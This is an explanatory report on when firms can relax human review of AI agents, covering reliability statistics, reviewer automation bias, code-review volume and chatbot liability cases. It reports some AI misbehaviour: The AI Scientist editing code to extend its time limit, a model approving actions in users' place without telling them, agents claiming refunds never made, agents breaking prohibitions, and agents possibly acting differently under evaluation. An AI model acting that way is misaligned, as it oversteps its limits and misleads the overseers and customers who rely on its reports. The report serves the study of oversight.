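Suppose a firm will let the operations agent delete customer records without approval once it can support a claim that fewer than 1 deletion in 1,000 goes wrong. If the agent fails with probability p each time and the failures are independent, the chance of n correct deletions in a row is (1 − p)^n. The firm needs a run so long that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5 per cent chance of achieving it by luck:

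0.999^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 error-free deletions support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives the approximate number of error-free attempts needed. The gate of 300 correct proposals suggested earlier supports only a claim of fewer than 1 error in 100. A clean run of 100 is weak evidence, since an agent that fails once in 50 attempts would complete such a run 13 per cent of the time.

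If the operations agent deletes records three times a week, it will take 19 years to complete 3,000 deletions. A single failure would raise the number required to about 4,700. Both figures assume that the firm notices every failure. If its reviewers detect only half of them, the firm needs about 6,000 apparently correct deletions to support the same claim.

Even a proven failure rate of 1 in 1,000 might not be good enough. At that rate, an agent that makes 156 deletions in a year has a 14 per cent chance of failing at least once. If each failure costs $5 million, the expected loss is $780,000 a year. Having an engineer approve every deletion, at $50 each, would cost $7,800. The argument about wasted attention is therefore weakest for rare actions whose failures are costly, because approving them takes little time.

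The agent's easier work can make its record look much stronger than it is. The figures in the table are invented and cover one year in which the agent made no errors.

| Action | Error-free runs | Failure rate the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Read a log | 50,000 | Below 1 in 16,700 |
| Edit a test copy | 5,000 | Below 1 in 1,670 |
| Delete customer records | 156 | Below 1 in 52 |
| All actions combined | 55,156 | Below 1 in 18,400 |

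The combined figure mostly reflects log reading, which makes up almost all of the agent's actions. It is weak evidence about deletions, for which the record can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. A firm should therefore loosen oversight separately for each type of action. Some products make this difficult. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a study of five commercial agents, found that users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, could turn automated review on or off only for all the tools in a session at once.

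Even within one type of action, some cases are harder than others. Deleting ten duplicate records is easier than removing a customer's data from several linked databases, and 3,000 successful deletions of duplicates wouldn't show that the agent can do the harder job. The firm could create thousands of difficult cases in a test copy of the databases, which would take days instead of years. This is worth doing, but the test's value depends on whether it includes the unusual conditions that cause real failures.

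### When the record no longer applies

Like a risk tier, a reliability record applies only to the system as it was when the record was made. The World Economic Forum wants test evidence tied to a specific configuration, which is hard to maintain when the system is updated often. Suppose the operations agent makes 200 production changes a month and its supplier replaces the underlying model every three months. Each model can build up a record of at most 600 changes, which, if all are error-free, supports a failure rate below 1 in 200. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 2,000, the point at which review stops being worthwhile, would take about 6,000 error-free changes, or two and a half years on the same model.

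Discarding the old record after every update would be excessive, because the agent's permissions and tasks may be the same and the new model may be better. But the new model can make fewer mistakes overall and still make a serious one that its predecessor never made. The firm can save past cases, particularly the failures, and rerun them on the new model in a test copy, and it can bring back approvals for a trial period. The Forum similarly recommends adding unusual cases from live use to the tests and repeating those tests regularly. But it warns that agents may behave deceptively during evaluation, so a good test score doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in live use.

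The work can also change while the software stays the same. If the brokerage agent answers questions well in October, that doesn't show it can handle the tax questions clients ask just before the April filing deadline.

Loosening should be easy to reverse. After a serious failure, the firm can restore approvals immediately and then investigate the cause. If the failure turns out to be harmless or unrelated to the agent, the firm will have lost some staff time, but waiting for certainty could allow the same error to happen again.

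### Trust and approval rates as evidence

Users often relax their supervision for reasons that have little to do with an agent's safety. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed software developers about how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 activities. Fifty-three per cent gave agents high autonomy for testing, compared with 39 per cent for security and compliance. However, autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. If a firm let each engineer decide when to stop approving actions, the same agent doing the same work could receive very different oversight.

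*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns from users' past approvals and checks in less often with those who usually say yes. In one test, a simulated user who had approved 95 per cent of past requests got fewer checkpoints on low-risk plans. Signs of serious risk, such as changes to security-sensitive files, still triggered a check whatever the user's history.

That limit is essential because a high approval rate may mean that users aren't reading the requests. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A system that treated those approvals as evidence that the agent was safe would reduce oversight for the people supervising the agent least carefully.

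Approval logs can also mislead because a model may have given the approval. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that when users set a tool to "Needs approval" in Claude, a model sometimes reviewed the action in their place without telling them. In one case, Claude created an email draft after such a review. An organisation that uses approvals as evidence therefore needs to record whether a person or a model gave each one.

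*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that an agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy suggests if people approve its actions as a formality. It recommends measuring how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A firm can also plant incorrect proposals in the queue and block them before they take effect. If engineers approve a planted request to delete the wrong table, their earlier approvals are poor evidence that the agent deserves more freedom.

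## The view that human review is weaker than these schemes assume

Planting errors in the queue can show that an engineer has stopped reading, but some critics think the problem goes well beyond inattention. They say most schemes assume that more human review always makes an agent safer. The World Economic Forum, for example, expects human supervisors to check consequential events in real time. Adding an approver cut the operations agent's score on Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula from 29.0 to 11.0, and it would have done so even if the approver couldn't tell a safe command from a dangerous one.

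Critics argue that a reviewer who lacks the knowledge, time or power to stop a mistake adds little safety. Such a reviewer may make things worse, because a firm may rely on the review to launch an agent it would otherwise consider too risky, and the reviewer who signed the approval may be blamed if the agent fails.

### What a reviewer needs

The fullest version of this argument comes from Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026. They argue that oversight works only if the people responsible for it have four things:

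- Knowledge: they understand what the agent can do, how it tends to fail and how its controls work.
- Observation: they can see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its final output.
- Control: they can direct the work, for instance by limiting the agent's tools or forbidding certain actions.
- Intervention: they can pause, redirect, undo or stop the work in time.

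Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is no use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Yet Passi and Singh found that the developers of the agents they observed concentrated on intervention and, to some extent, control. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Suppose a reviewer at the brokerage sees the reply "You can withdraw this money without a tax penalty" above a button marked "Approve". The reviewer can stop the reply but can't tell whether the agent looked up the right type of account.

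Giving the reviewer a complete record doesn't necessarily help. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which a reviewer reading 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to read.

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code handle ordinary research tasks. In one test, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed.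 The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

A brokerage agent could make the same kind of mistake by quoting a fee from last year's price list. If the fee hasn't changed, a reviewer who checks only the amount will approve the reply, and the agent will keep using the old list until the fee changes. The laboratory case shows that such failures can happen, though not how often. The scientists who caught this one were testing the agent rather than relying on it.

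Passi and Singh also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. So a clean record may justify fewer checks while also making the remaining checks less dependable.

They warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They propose sharing responsibility between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. They say builders should let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, offer clear controls for limiting an agent before it starts, and highlight the information a particular user needs instead of showing everything. Deployers should secure the right to inspect records after an incident, and decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its passwords or challenge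 its output. They should also give reviewers training and working time, and support them with team reviews and organisation-wide audits.

These proposals are sensible, but Passi and Singh don't measure whether they reduce errors. Some would also take a lot of staff time, and proper oversight may use up much of the time a firm bought the agent to save.

### Green's case against relying on oversight policies

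Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, had already made a similar argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green examined 41 policies and found that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. Because the policies still seem to guarantee oversight, they make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and let agencies and their suppliers shift the blame for harm to the staff who operate the algorithms.

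Working conditions are part of the problem. *Green*, a University of Michigan news item (Hindi, 2025), quotes Green as saying that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

Green would make "institutional oversight" the main safeguard instead of human oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public would review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

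A company won't hold a public vote on its chatbot, but it can adopt the rule about evidence. Before a risk committee counts an approver as a control, it could ask what share of errors approvers catch under realistic conditions. If nobody knows, the committee would assess the agent as though it had no approver. The main danger is that a firm might use the lack of evidence as an excuse to drop review and launch the agent anyway. Green's proposal avoids this by making the agency prove its case before using the algorithm.

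### Experiments with wrong advice

Medicine offers some of the best evidence on how well professionals catch a model's errors, because researchers can plant errors in test cases without endangering patients.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

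Physicians offered the original advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those offered the flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the gap on those cases could be around 28 points if the errors had no effect on the others. About 70 per cent of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so the averages include some who did not.

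The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice, and the gap combines both. It does show that training isn't enough by itself. Reed and colleagues also warn that people may start to rubber-stamp an AI's suggestions, and they expect firms to counter this through staff training and organisational processes, but the physicians in the trial had more AI training than many office reviewers will get.

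Experience only partly protects reviewers from an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and an error rate of 30 per cent is far above what a firm would tolerate in a live agent. The early run of correct suggestions is realistic, though, because people come to trust a good agent in the same way.

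Reviewers may do better if they can see the agent's sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians, who made 736 decisions on dermatology questions. Each physician answered a question alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could change their own answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

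The averages obscure a serious weakness, which is that physicians often gave up a correct answer when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong one. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI's answer in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported it. These numbers are small, and some questions in the second group may have been harder. Even so, the result is a warning for any firm that plans to help reviewers by attaching sources to each reply.

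Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that the AI alone answered about 87.5 per cent of 192 questions correctly, which is better than the physicians did with its help. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions aren't identical, but other research has found similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two randomised trials in which physicians working with a model didn't clearly outperform the model alone. For an organisation deciding whether to add a reviewer to an agent, comparing the AI alone with the AI plus a person matters more than the usual comparison of people with and without AI.

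Reviewers can also fail by ignoring the AI's advice. The European Commission studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair. An early account from the EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Commission, says that participants largely ignored the recommendations and followed their own preferences, such as considering some nationalities more reliable than others. This could explain why they treated the two systems alike. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Using the fair system did reduce gender bias, so improving the system helped where oversight had not.

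### Where review worked

Review can be very effective when the reviewer already knows what the output should contain. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A clinician who was in the room can recognise a wrong dose or a missing "not" without investigating. But omissions are harder to spot, according to the same paper, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

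Specialists can also resist AI errors when they can examine the evidence themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 AI-assisted observations. Adopting an AI error made a pathologist less accurate in only 12 of them, or 0.2 per cent. The figure is so low partly because the AI was wrong only 120 times. As a share of those errors, it is 10 per cent, which is still far better than the radiologists did with mammograms.

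Evidence from everyday practice is harder to interpret. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers couldn't reliably distinguish notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from notes by physicians who hadn't. The physicians evidently weren't copying the assessments, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake in one.

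These results suggest that the share of errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on the task. The simple cost model at the start used a catch rate of 60 per cent for client replies, but a firm shouldn't assume a rate for its own reviewers without measuring it.

### Twice as much code, less human review

The experiments can't show what happens when an agent produces more work than its reviewers can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored.

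The total volume of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap.

| Share of code changes with... | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes with no human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total number of changes tripled, so roughly nine times as many changes went without human review. Yet the share of changes that someone later reverted, or undid, didn't rise.

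This is reasonable evidence that quality didn't collapse. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or many of the missing comments would have prevented little harm. He and colleagues also found that reviewers hadn't simply approved AI-authored changes without scrutiny. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and after adjusting for size, these changes received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to acceptance.

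But the revert rate is a weak measure of how good the reviews were. Developers can't revert a faulty change until someone notices the fault, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. They also often repair a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and that they can't rule out that developers gave AI the safer work. And if the volume of changes triples while the share of bad ones stays the same, three times as many bad changes reach users.

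Open-source projects show a similar but less even pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among heavily automated contributors, called "fleet operators" in the paper, the rate fell below 30 per cent. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written changes, so AI probably isn't the whole explanation.

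### How many hours 2,000 replies take

Suppose the brokerage agent drafts 2,000 replies a day and reviewers spend three minutes on each, enough to look up the client's account and check a fee. That takes 100 hours a day, or about 17 people reviewing for six hours each. If 2 per cent of the replies contain an error and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those, 16 of the 40 faulty replies still reach clients each day.

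Three minutes may be too little. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each AI-drafted note, though notes are usually longer than chat replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots edited nearly every AI-drafted reply before sending it, and measured time savings were inconsistent.

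A manager who can't hire 17 reviewers might halve the time for each reply. The catch rates here are assumptions.

| Time per reply | Hours a day | Errors caught | Errors sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 100 | 24 (60%) | 16 |
| 90 seconds | 50 | 16 (40%) | 24 |
| 90 seconds | 50 | 12 (30%) | 28 |

At the earlier figures of $500 per error and $3 for a three-minute review, halving the review time pays off only if reviewers still catch more than 45 per cent of the errors. Careful review saves the firm and its clients $6,000 a day after staff costs. The faster version saves $5,000 at a 40 per cent catch rate and $3,000 at 30 per cent. Faster review can still look more efficient, because at a 40 per cent catch rate each error caught takes about three hours of work, compared with just over four hours at the slower pace.

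How much the catch rate would fall is uncertain. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent), they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong advice, and time pressure didn't change that rate. However, their estimates were further from the truth when they were short of time. The researchers had too little data for formal tests, but the results raise the possibility that hurried reviewers let through worse errors rather than more of them.

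A second reviewer is another option. If two people each catch 60 per cent of errors independently, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent get past both, or about six a day. But reading everything twice takes 200 hours, and the reviewers won't really be independent, because a wrong answer with a convincing citation is likely to fool both.

### What could make review stronger

Supporters of human review accept much of this evidence but argue that reviews should be better organised, starting with fewer, more carefully chosen checkpoints.

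Chanda and colleagues' results suggest how much a firm could gain by choosing which replies to review. For about 38 of the 192 questions, physicians judged that no citation supported the AI's answer. Those questions, a fifth of the total, accounted for roughly 13 of the AI's 24 errors. If the brokerage could sort its replies equally well, it would send 400 a day to reviewers, and these would include about 22 of the 40 errors. Spending six minutes on each would take 40 hours. If the extra time raised the catch rate to 80 per cent, reviewers would stop about 18 errors. Skimming every reply at a 40 per cent catch rate would take 50 hours and stop 16. However, the other 18 errors would go unreviewed, and they would be in the replies that look best supported. Physicians did the sorting in the experiment, so a firm would first have to find out whether software can do it equally well.

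The evidence is better for telling reviewers where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a rating produced by three other language models and a red, amber or green light. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could therefore be small, and the trial can't show whether it came from the general accuracy figure or the case-by-case light. A green light on a wrong answer might also make reviewers less careful.

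A good cue can be simple. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh visited, the lead researcher checked one analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right legs. The lines should alternate as the fly walks, so a glance shows whether something has gone badly wrong. The plot wouldn't show that every label had shifted by one video frame, an error that can occur when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one. A firm needs to know which errors a quick check can't reveal, and use another check for those.

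Some designers would make reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the agent's. This may help, but the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still gave up correct answers in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the AI's mistake. Answering first would also be very slow for 2,000 replies a day.

Seeded test errors are useful mainly for measurement. If the brokerage adds ten known errors a day to the queue and blocks them from going out, it will have 100 results after ten working days. If reviewers catch 60, the true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. The seeds add only 0.5 per cent to the reviewers' work. Airports test their screeners in the same way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Testers approved most of the commands Anthropic planted, which shows that seeding can expose weak review. The experiments described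 here don't test whether regular seeding makes reviewers of AI agents more careful. The seeds also need to resemble real mistakes, including well-cited ones, or reviewers may learn to spot only the fakes.

The case for rotating reviewers is weaker. A fresh reviewer may be less tired and less used to trusting the agent, but none of these studies tested rotation. Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest a drawback, because inexperienced readers followed wrong suggestions far more often than very experienced readers did. It would be safer to rotate experienced staff between reviewing and other work than to bring in people who don't know the subject. Managers could use seeded errors to check whether reviewers catch fewer towards the end of a shift, and set shift lengths accordingly.

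Narrowing the agent's authority makes the outcome depend less on review. Suppose 10 of the agent's 40 daily errors concern tax, and the firm makes it send clients with tax questions to a licensed adviser, leaving 30 errors. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of errors then let 12 through instead of 16, and if their catch rate falls to 30 per cent, they let 21 through instead of 28. The firm doesn't need a trial to show that the restriction prevents the agent's tax errors, because the agent has no means of sending a tax answer. It's less clear how much useful work the firm gives up, since the advisers now have to answer every tax question, including the many that the agent would have got right.

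The limit has to be set where the agent can't change it, as with the permission settings in PegasusAI Studio, so that it holds even when the agent works against it. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, in which some experiments ran past the developers' time limit. Instead of making the experiments faster, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

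## Whether replies to customers need approval before they are sent

A client can act on a reply within minutes, and after that the firm can't take it back. Some specialists therefore think a person should approve anything a client may rely on before it is sent, and Surapani and colleagues would require approval for external messages in general. Others think a firm can protect its clients just as well by approving the agent's source material, running automated checks on each reply and reading a sample afterwards. The choice affects the firm's costs, because carefully reviewing the brokerage agent's 2,000 daily replies would take about 17 people.

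Approval also takes time that the customer may not have. Popa (2026), in *„Nu am cont. Cum să mă loghez?”* ("I don't have an account. How do I log in?"), describes a US bank customer trying to pay a credit card bill on the day it was due. If such a customer asks how to pay and the reply waits until the next morning for approval, a correct answer could come too late to avoid a late fee.

### What wrong replies have cost

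The best-known case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved a few hundred dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the decision, the site's chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the rule on the page it linked to excluded requests made after the trip.

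Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two one-way tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't refund the difference. Before the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site.

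The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so it was liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal ordered it to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. Business Law Today notes that the ruling is not a court decision, but treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do.

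The case is weaker support for prior approval than it may seem. The tribunal required reasonable care, which a firm can take without having someone read each reply. Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, but Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it may well have been sending standard wording that an employee had written. If so, the airline needed someone to check that wording against the actual rule. Moffatt also phoned the airline the same day, but speaking to a person didn't prevent the mistake. He got an estimate of the reduced fare, but there is no evidence that the representative said anything about applying after the trip.

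A more recent case did involve a language model. In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that switching between computers logged them out. The company's AI support assistant replied by email that this was a new policy, but no such policy existed. Some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions, and a co-founder, Michael Truell, apologised publicly. Cursor was using AI to answer support emails first, without a person approving each answer. The company responded by labelling AI replies, which warns customers to be careful but doesn't make the replies more accurate.

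By July 2026, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) was reporting that courts, regulators and insurers were making businesses pay when chatbots invented answers that sounded like policy. In November, by contrast, The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reported that major US banks were changing their terms to make customers fully liable for incorrect transfers caused by AI assistants. Such terms are easier to defend when the customer chose the assistant than when the bank supplied it. Moffatt's case doesn't settle whether they are enforceable, because Air Canada tried to rely on its contract but never produced the relevant part.

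A wrong reply to one customer usually costs the firm little, but the danger is that the agent will repeat it to many others. If the same wording had misled 1,000 passengers to the same extent, the damages would have come to about $650,000. Most of those passengers would probably never have brought a claim and would have borne the loss themselves.

### How well agents follow a company's policy

Researchers test customer-service agents in simulated companies. In τ-bench and its successors, a language model plays a customer with a request, and the agent must follow a written policy while using tools to look up and change records. A measure called pass^k gives the chance that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of k tries. Consistency matters because a firm's customers ask the same questions many times.

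Some of the older tests are unreliable. Princeton warns on its *Benchmark* page for the original airline version that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults. Some answer keys contradict the policy, for instance by requiring the agent to cancel a flight when the policy forbids it. Princeton therefore also offers a cleaned version with 26 tasks. The top score on the airline part of the successor test was 80.0 per cent on 20 November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, though OpenRouter runs the test mainly to compare the companies that host models.

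*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much harder banking test, gives agents 97 tasks and a library of 698 documents covering products, procedures and internal rules. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions mean the agent has to cancel it instead. In March, the best agent completed 25.5 per cent of tasks on one try, and no agent completed more than 13.4 per cent of them on all four tries. Finding the right documents was only part of the problem, because the best score was still only 39.7 per cent when the researchers supplied them.

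By December, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which comes from the same project, was 51.3 per cent, twice the March figure. The best agent still failed almost half the tasks. But those tasks require nearly ten tool calls on average, and one mistake can fail the whole task, whereas many real customers just want to know their balance. The score therefore doesn't mean that half of an agent's replies to real customers would be wrong.

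Scores are higher on more routine work. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) tested 16 systems on 555 customer-record tasks, such as refunds, bookings and account changes. The best system averaged 85.5 per cent over three rounds and succeeded all three times on 78.2 per cent of the tasks. Customer support was the hardest of the nine business areas, and the 16 systems averaged 56 per cent on it in the first round.

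If the best system's failures had been random, it would have completed only about 63 per cent of tasks three times running (0.855³). It actually completed 78 per cent, which means it tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly. A firm can therefore find out which requests its agent handles badly and send them to staff. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) suggests checking requests with several connected goals, instructions for what to do if the first choice isn't available, or actions that change records.

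An agent's reply can be acceptable even when the work behind it is wrong or incomplete, as Banerjee and colleagues found in 650 of the first-round runs. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it has issued a refund without calling the refund tool. An approver who sees only the reply would miss this, but software that compares the reply with the tool log could catch it.

Agents can also reach the right result in the wrong way. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in regulated services, including banking, insurance and healthcare. The agents got the right result in 69 per cent of runs, but did so while following the required process in only 14 per cent. In banking the figures were 94 and 6 per cent. In one example, a customer reports an unauthorised transaction orally, and the bank requires written confirmation. US rules oblige the bank to tell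 the customer that confirmation is needed and where to send it. An agent can file the dispute correctly but fail to tell the customer this.

These results probably make current agents look worse than they are, since the seven models didn't include the strongest of late 2026. A language model also did part of the grading. It agreed with an expert on 88 per cent of the 120 runs that the researchers had used to refine it, and when it marked a run as a failure, the expert nearly always agreed. Even so, the study shows why checking the final answer isn't enough. A firm can make its software refuse to file a dispute until the log shows that the customer has received the notice. *PolicyGuide* (2026) proposes guiding the agent through the whole workflow rather than guarding a single action.

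### Staff-checked drafts and direct replies

Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has tried AI replies to customers both with and without staff approval on its Taobao shopping platform. In early 2024, it gave a random half of 5,940 fairly new service staff an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Staff could send the draft, edit it or ignore it. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI in Action* that access to the assistant raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days didn't change.

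Staff sent drafts unedited about three times as often as they edited them. Unedited use rose during the trial, while editing stayed roughly level. Staff may have read the unedited drafts carefully and found nothing to change, but a firm can't assume they did. The assistant also lowered the best staff's ratings and caused more of their customers to have to come back, possibly because using it disrupted the way they handled several chats at once.

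In August 2024, Alibaba let an AI agent reply directly to customers on standard issues while a member of staff supervised. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 302 staff who supervised the agent with 345 who handled every chat themselves. On standard issues, chats were 16.8 per cent shorter with the agent and repeat contacts within seven days didn't change significantly, but ratings were 0.412 points lower.

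The researchers then matched 11,069 of the supervised chats with similar ones that staff had handled alone. The differences below are relative to those staff-only chats.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software handed over a technical problem | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software handed over a frustrated customer | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
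| Supervisor took over first | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| AI finished alone | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

When the AI finished alone, customers rated the service lower but were no more likely to return with the same problem. Wang and colleagues think the lower ratings reflect the AI's communication style more than its ability to solve the problem.

The two trials do not establish that drafts are better than direct replies, even though drafts raised ratings and direct replies lowered them. The trials used different AI systems and different staff, and the second tested direct replies only on standard issues, which made up about 6 per cent of chats. The drafting assistant dates from 2023 and the agent from 2024, so neither trial shows what current models can do. More seriously, neither trial measured whether the answers were correct. Repeat contacts are a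 poor measure of correctness, because a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to come back until it causes trouble.

### Approving the content instead of each reply

A firm can have an expert approve a set of answers once and make the agent choose among them. The agent works out what the customer is asking and sends the matching paragraph word for word, with software filling in details such as a fee or date from the official record. If no paragraph fits, the agent hands the customer to a person. This avoids invented policies like the one-device limit that embarrassed Cursor, since nobody would have approved a paragraph stating it.

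The agent can still choose the wrong paragraph, such as the standard answer on withdrawals for a client whose account follows different rules. In the banking test, agents often failed even when they had the right documents, which suggests that this risk is serious when an answer depends on several documents. Approved content therefore suits questions whose answer is the same for everyone or depends on one fact that software can look up.

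Approved text can also go out of date, or be wrong from the start. To avoid Air Canada's problem, a firm can keep each rule in one place that both the website and the agent draw on, so that they can't contradict each other. It can also give each approved paragraph an owner and an expiry date, after which the agent stops using it until someone rechecks it.

Before the agent shows any account data, the firm has to know who is asking. Approving the reply helps little, because a reviewer who reads "Your balance is $48,210" can't tell whether the client or a thief asked. A login with a second step, such as a code sent to the client's phone, is a much better safeguard. The system that holds the accounts should then release only that client's records, whatever the agent requests.

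Instructions to the agent aren't a reliable substitute for such limits. Some tasks in Banerjee and colleagues' test prohibited actions such as changing a protected record or using another person's details, and agents broke a prohibition in about 9 per cent of runs of those tasks. That figure includes attempts the tool refused, and in practice such a refusal would protect the customer.

### When a person should take over

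Some conversations should go to a person whatever the agent could have answered. A reasonable set of triggers would be:

- Complaints, including those that don't use the word, such as "this is the third time I've asked".
- Requests for advice on what to buy, sell or withdraw, which may bring extra legal duties.
- Signs that the client may be vulnerable, such as a mention of a death, serious illness or debt.
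- Proposed refusals of a claim or refund.
- Questions for which there is no approved answer.
- Any request for a person.

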